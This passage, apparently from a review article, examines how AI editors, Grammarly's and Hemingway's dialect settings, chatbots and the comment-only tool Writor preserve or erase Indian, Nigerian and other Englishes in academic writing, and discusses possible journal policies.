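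Some of the preserved wording may not count as a success. The researchers say one model, Mistral-7B, sometimes kept a word such as "kindly" but lost the respect for rank that it expresses in Indian English. This "false preservation" rose from 8% to 23% under the new instruction. The figure is hard to interpret because the phrase in their example is the same before and after editing.

A stricter method worked better. The researchers marked the regional expressions in 200 texts and constrained the model to copy them, which reduced erasure by 47%. The method relies on a list of 108 usages, only 24 of them Nigerian, and doesn't protect usages that aren't on it. Expanding the list for academic prose would take work, but an author could easily add the few expressions that matter in one paper.

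None of these tests involved academic papers, and no speakers of the three varieties judged the results. The researchers checked them partly with another language model, which could share the bias they were trying to measure.

### What Grammarly's Indian English setting does

Some tools let users choose a variety of English from a menu. In its *Spring 2023 Product Updates* (2023), Grammarly announced an Indian English setting that supports 500 additional words, 13,000 proper nouns, and "syntax patterns used in Indian English".

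The setting therefore adds 26 times as many names as ordinary words. The added names are useful because they keep the program from underlining a coauthor's surname or the name of a village in Kerala, but they have little to do with grammar. The syntax patterns matter more for academic prose, but Grammarly does not list them in the announcement.

According to its support page, Grammarly offers American, British, Canadian, Australian and Indian English, and the choice affects grammar and punctuation as well as spelling. It has no Nigerian, Singaporean, Philippine or Irish option. When Grammarly flags usage that is regular in Philippine English, a Filipino writer therefore has no matching setting to choose.

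Another Grammarly feature, its fluency suggestions, could work against the Indian setting. Grammarly advertises both in *Get Ahead with Better Writing*, a page for Indian customers, and says the suggestions help you "write more naturally when English isn't your first language". Many educated Indians learned English as a second language and write it by Indian norms. If the suggestions follow American or British usage, they could replace expressions that the Indian setting accepts.

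Hemingway Editor, a rival program, offers more choice. According to its *How to set your preferred English dialect*, the paid version can adapt spelling, grammar and AI features to seven varieties of English, including Indian, Irish and South African. By default, it follows the user's browser settings, so a researcher in Lagos whose browser is set to American English may get American suggestions without choosing them.

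No independent test of either company's settings seems to have been published, though one would be fairly easy to run. Linguists have listed 22 features of Indian English, so researchers could put sentences containing them through Grammarly with the American setting and then with the Indian one. Including real errors would show whether the Indian setting still corrects them.

### Asking a chatbot for another English

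A chatbot has no such fixed list of varieties, so a writer can ask it for any variety. The attempts that Ugwuanyi and colleagues published went badly. Requests for Nigerian English produced Pidgin, and British spelling soon lapsed. Christian Mair, who made some of these attempts, sees a paradox in the results because chatbots' formal English is becoming more uniform while requests for other varieties bring more Pidgin and Creole into their output.

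These were informal attempts, but a larger test also found that asking for a particular variety of English is unreliable. When Nayeem and Rafiei asked models for British English, the answers moved toward British usage, but the American default sometimes remained.

A model that can recognise a variety of English may not write in it. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026) gave models 100 excerpts from recorded conversations. With its reasoning mode on, Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best at identifying features of African American English, scoring 0.91 out of 1. But when the models had to continue the conversations, the same version of Gemini used African American English the least. All the models used it less than the human speakers did.

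De Timmerman and colleagues published their study in November 2026 but tested models from 2025. No comparable test seems to cover the leading models of late 2026, so it is unclear whether they do better. The British spelling problem would be easy to test with Nayeem and Rafiei's list of matching American and British forms. Someone could ask a new model for a long text in British English, count the American forms, and check whether they become more common toward the end.

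Further training does help models write in a particular variety of English. In *DiaLLM* (2026), Painter, Srirag and colleagues trained three families of open models on texts from the International Corpus of English, which covers many national varieties, and then adapted them to Australian, Indian or Northern British English. When the adaptation targeted one variety, people or classifiers could reliably recognise the output as dialectal.

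But academic authors may not need recognisable dialect, since Nigerian academics' abstracts contain few local usages. Rewarding a model for sounding as Nigerian as possible could bring back the caricature. Rewards were also an imperfect guide in Painter and colleagues' study, where the method that optimised hardest for dialect was not the one human judges found most dialectal.

### British and Chinese scholars on request

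A writer could also describe the author to the tool instead of naming a variety of English. In *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states*, Jackson, Li and Edelstein (2026) had Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, write 270 introductions to research articles. They told the model to write as a British or Chinese academic or student, and used the same 45 tasks for both nationalities.

The researchers then examined the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing each word. A simple classifier using these numbers could tell the British texts from the Chinese ones with 97% accuracy. But across the complete texts, the researchers found no significant differences between nationalities in grammar, vocabulary or expressions of stance, such as hedges.

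Naming the author's nationality therefore affected the model's calculations without clearly changing how it wrote. The accuracy may be high simply because each prompt stated the nationality and the activations carried that information forward. The study also has limited bearing on editing, since the model wrote new text and China has no established English norm. Still, it suggests that adding "I am a Chinese researcher" to a request may do little to preserve a particular way of writing.

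### Tools that comment instead of rewriting

A tool that never rewrites sentences cannot replace the writer's English. Liu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) describe such a tool, Writor, in *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought*. They modelled it on university writing centres, where tutors help students with their drafts.

American writing centres went through a similar debate decades ago. In the 1940s, many mainly corrected students' papers. From the 1980s, they moved toward helping students make their own revisions, partly because of worries about plagiarism and who owned the finished work. A tutor might explain how a passage comes across to a reader and ask what the student meant, without rewriting it.

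Six of the ten tutors Liu and colleagues interviewed stressed preserving students' original meaning and personal characteristics. Writor takes the same approach. It helps writers set goals, praises as well as criticizes, and discusses the draft, but does not write text for them to copy.

Thirty writing teachers, tutors and AI researchers reviewed the tool. They rated its approach to feedback as equal to or better than that of commercial chatbots, and the teachers most sceptical of AI supported it most strongly. But the review did not test the tool with students or measure whether drafts improved or kept more of the writer's own English.

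The approach could be slow for L2 researchers. An author who doesn't know whether a sentence needs "a" or "the" gains little from being asked, and many researchers use AI to save time on such things. As a compromise, a tool could correct plain errors directly and ask about anything that might be deliberate. For example, it could point out that "avail of" is normal in Ireland but may be unfamiliar elsewhere, then let the author decide. It would still have to recognise the usage as Irish, which current correctors often fail to do.

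Even comments can push writers toward one standard. A student who reads in Writor's feedback that a late thesis confuses readers may move the thesis, even though the tool wrote none of the text. To test this, researchers could give writers from several countries either Writor or an ordinary chatbot, then compare how much of their original phrasing and order of argument the two groups kept.

### What journals could ask of authors and reviewers

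Journals' rules on AI have mostly concerned honesty and authorship, not varieties of English. Sender Dovchin says the *Australian Review of Applied Linguistics* had no AI policy when she finished her term as editor, about two years before the discussion that Ugwuanyi and colleagues published. Some journals now tell reviewers not to use AI, and some ask authors to declare their use of it. Authors can do this with a standard form, the Artificial Intelligence Disclosure statement, but Maria Kuteeva thinks many use AI without declaring it.

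Disclosure lets an editor know that a tool was used, but it doesn't preserve the author's wording. An author can truthfully declare that ChatGPT "improved the language" of a paper even if the tool removed every local usage. To protect those usages, a policy would have to specify which changes are unnecessary.

Dovchin fears that AI reviewers would misread papers about translanguaging. If they also misjudge local usage, banning AI from peer review might help, but only partly, because human reviewers object to local phrases such as "avail of" too.

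Several scholars in the discussion want guidance that addresses variation in English. Esther Airemionkhale suggests giving reviewers resources on World Englishes so that they don't assume a different usage is wrong. Iker Erdocia recommends inclusive guidelines for reviewers, editors and doctoral examiners, and editing help for authors who need it. Mair would leave the details to each field, though he thinks it would be outrageous for a journal on World Englishes to recognise only one standard.

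These proposals appear to be untested, as does the use of disclosure rules to protect varieties of English. There is indirect evidence that guidance can matter, at least for AI reviewers. When researchers told three models to give substantial weight to style, some began to strongly favour native-sounding papers. Researchers could test the opposite instruction, to accept established varieties of English, on the same papers.

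Testing human reviewers would require a separate experiment. Researchers could give reviewers papers containing both real errors and established local usages, and have half the reviewers read a page on World Englishes first. If the guidance worked, those reviewers would object less than the others to the local usages but just as much to the errors. If they objected less to both, the guidance would only have made them more lenient.

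A copyeditor can still remove "many researches" after acceptance, even if a well-informed reviewer left it alone. Journals could therefore ask authors which variety of English they are writing in and which expressions they want to keep, then pass their answers to the copyeditor and any correction software.
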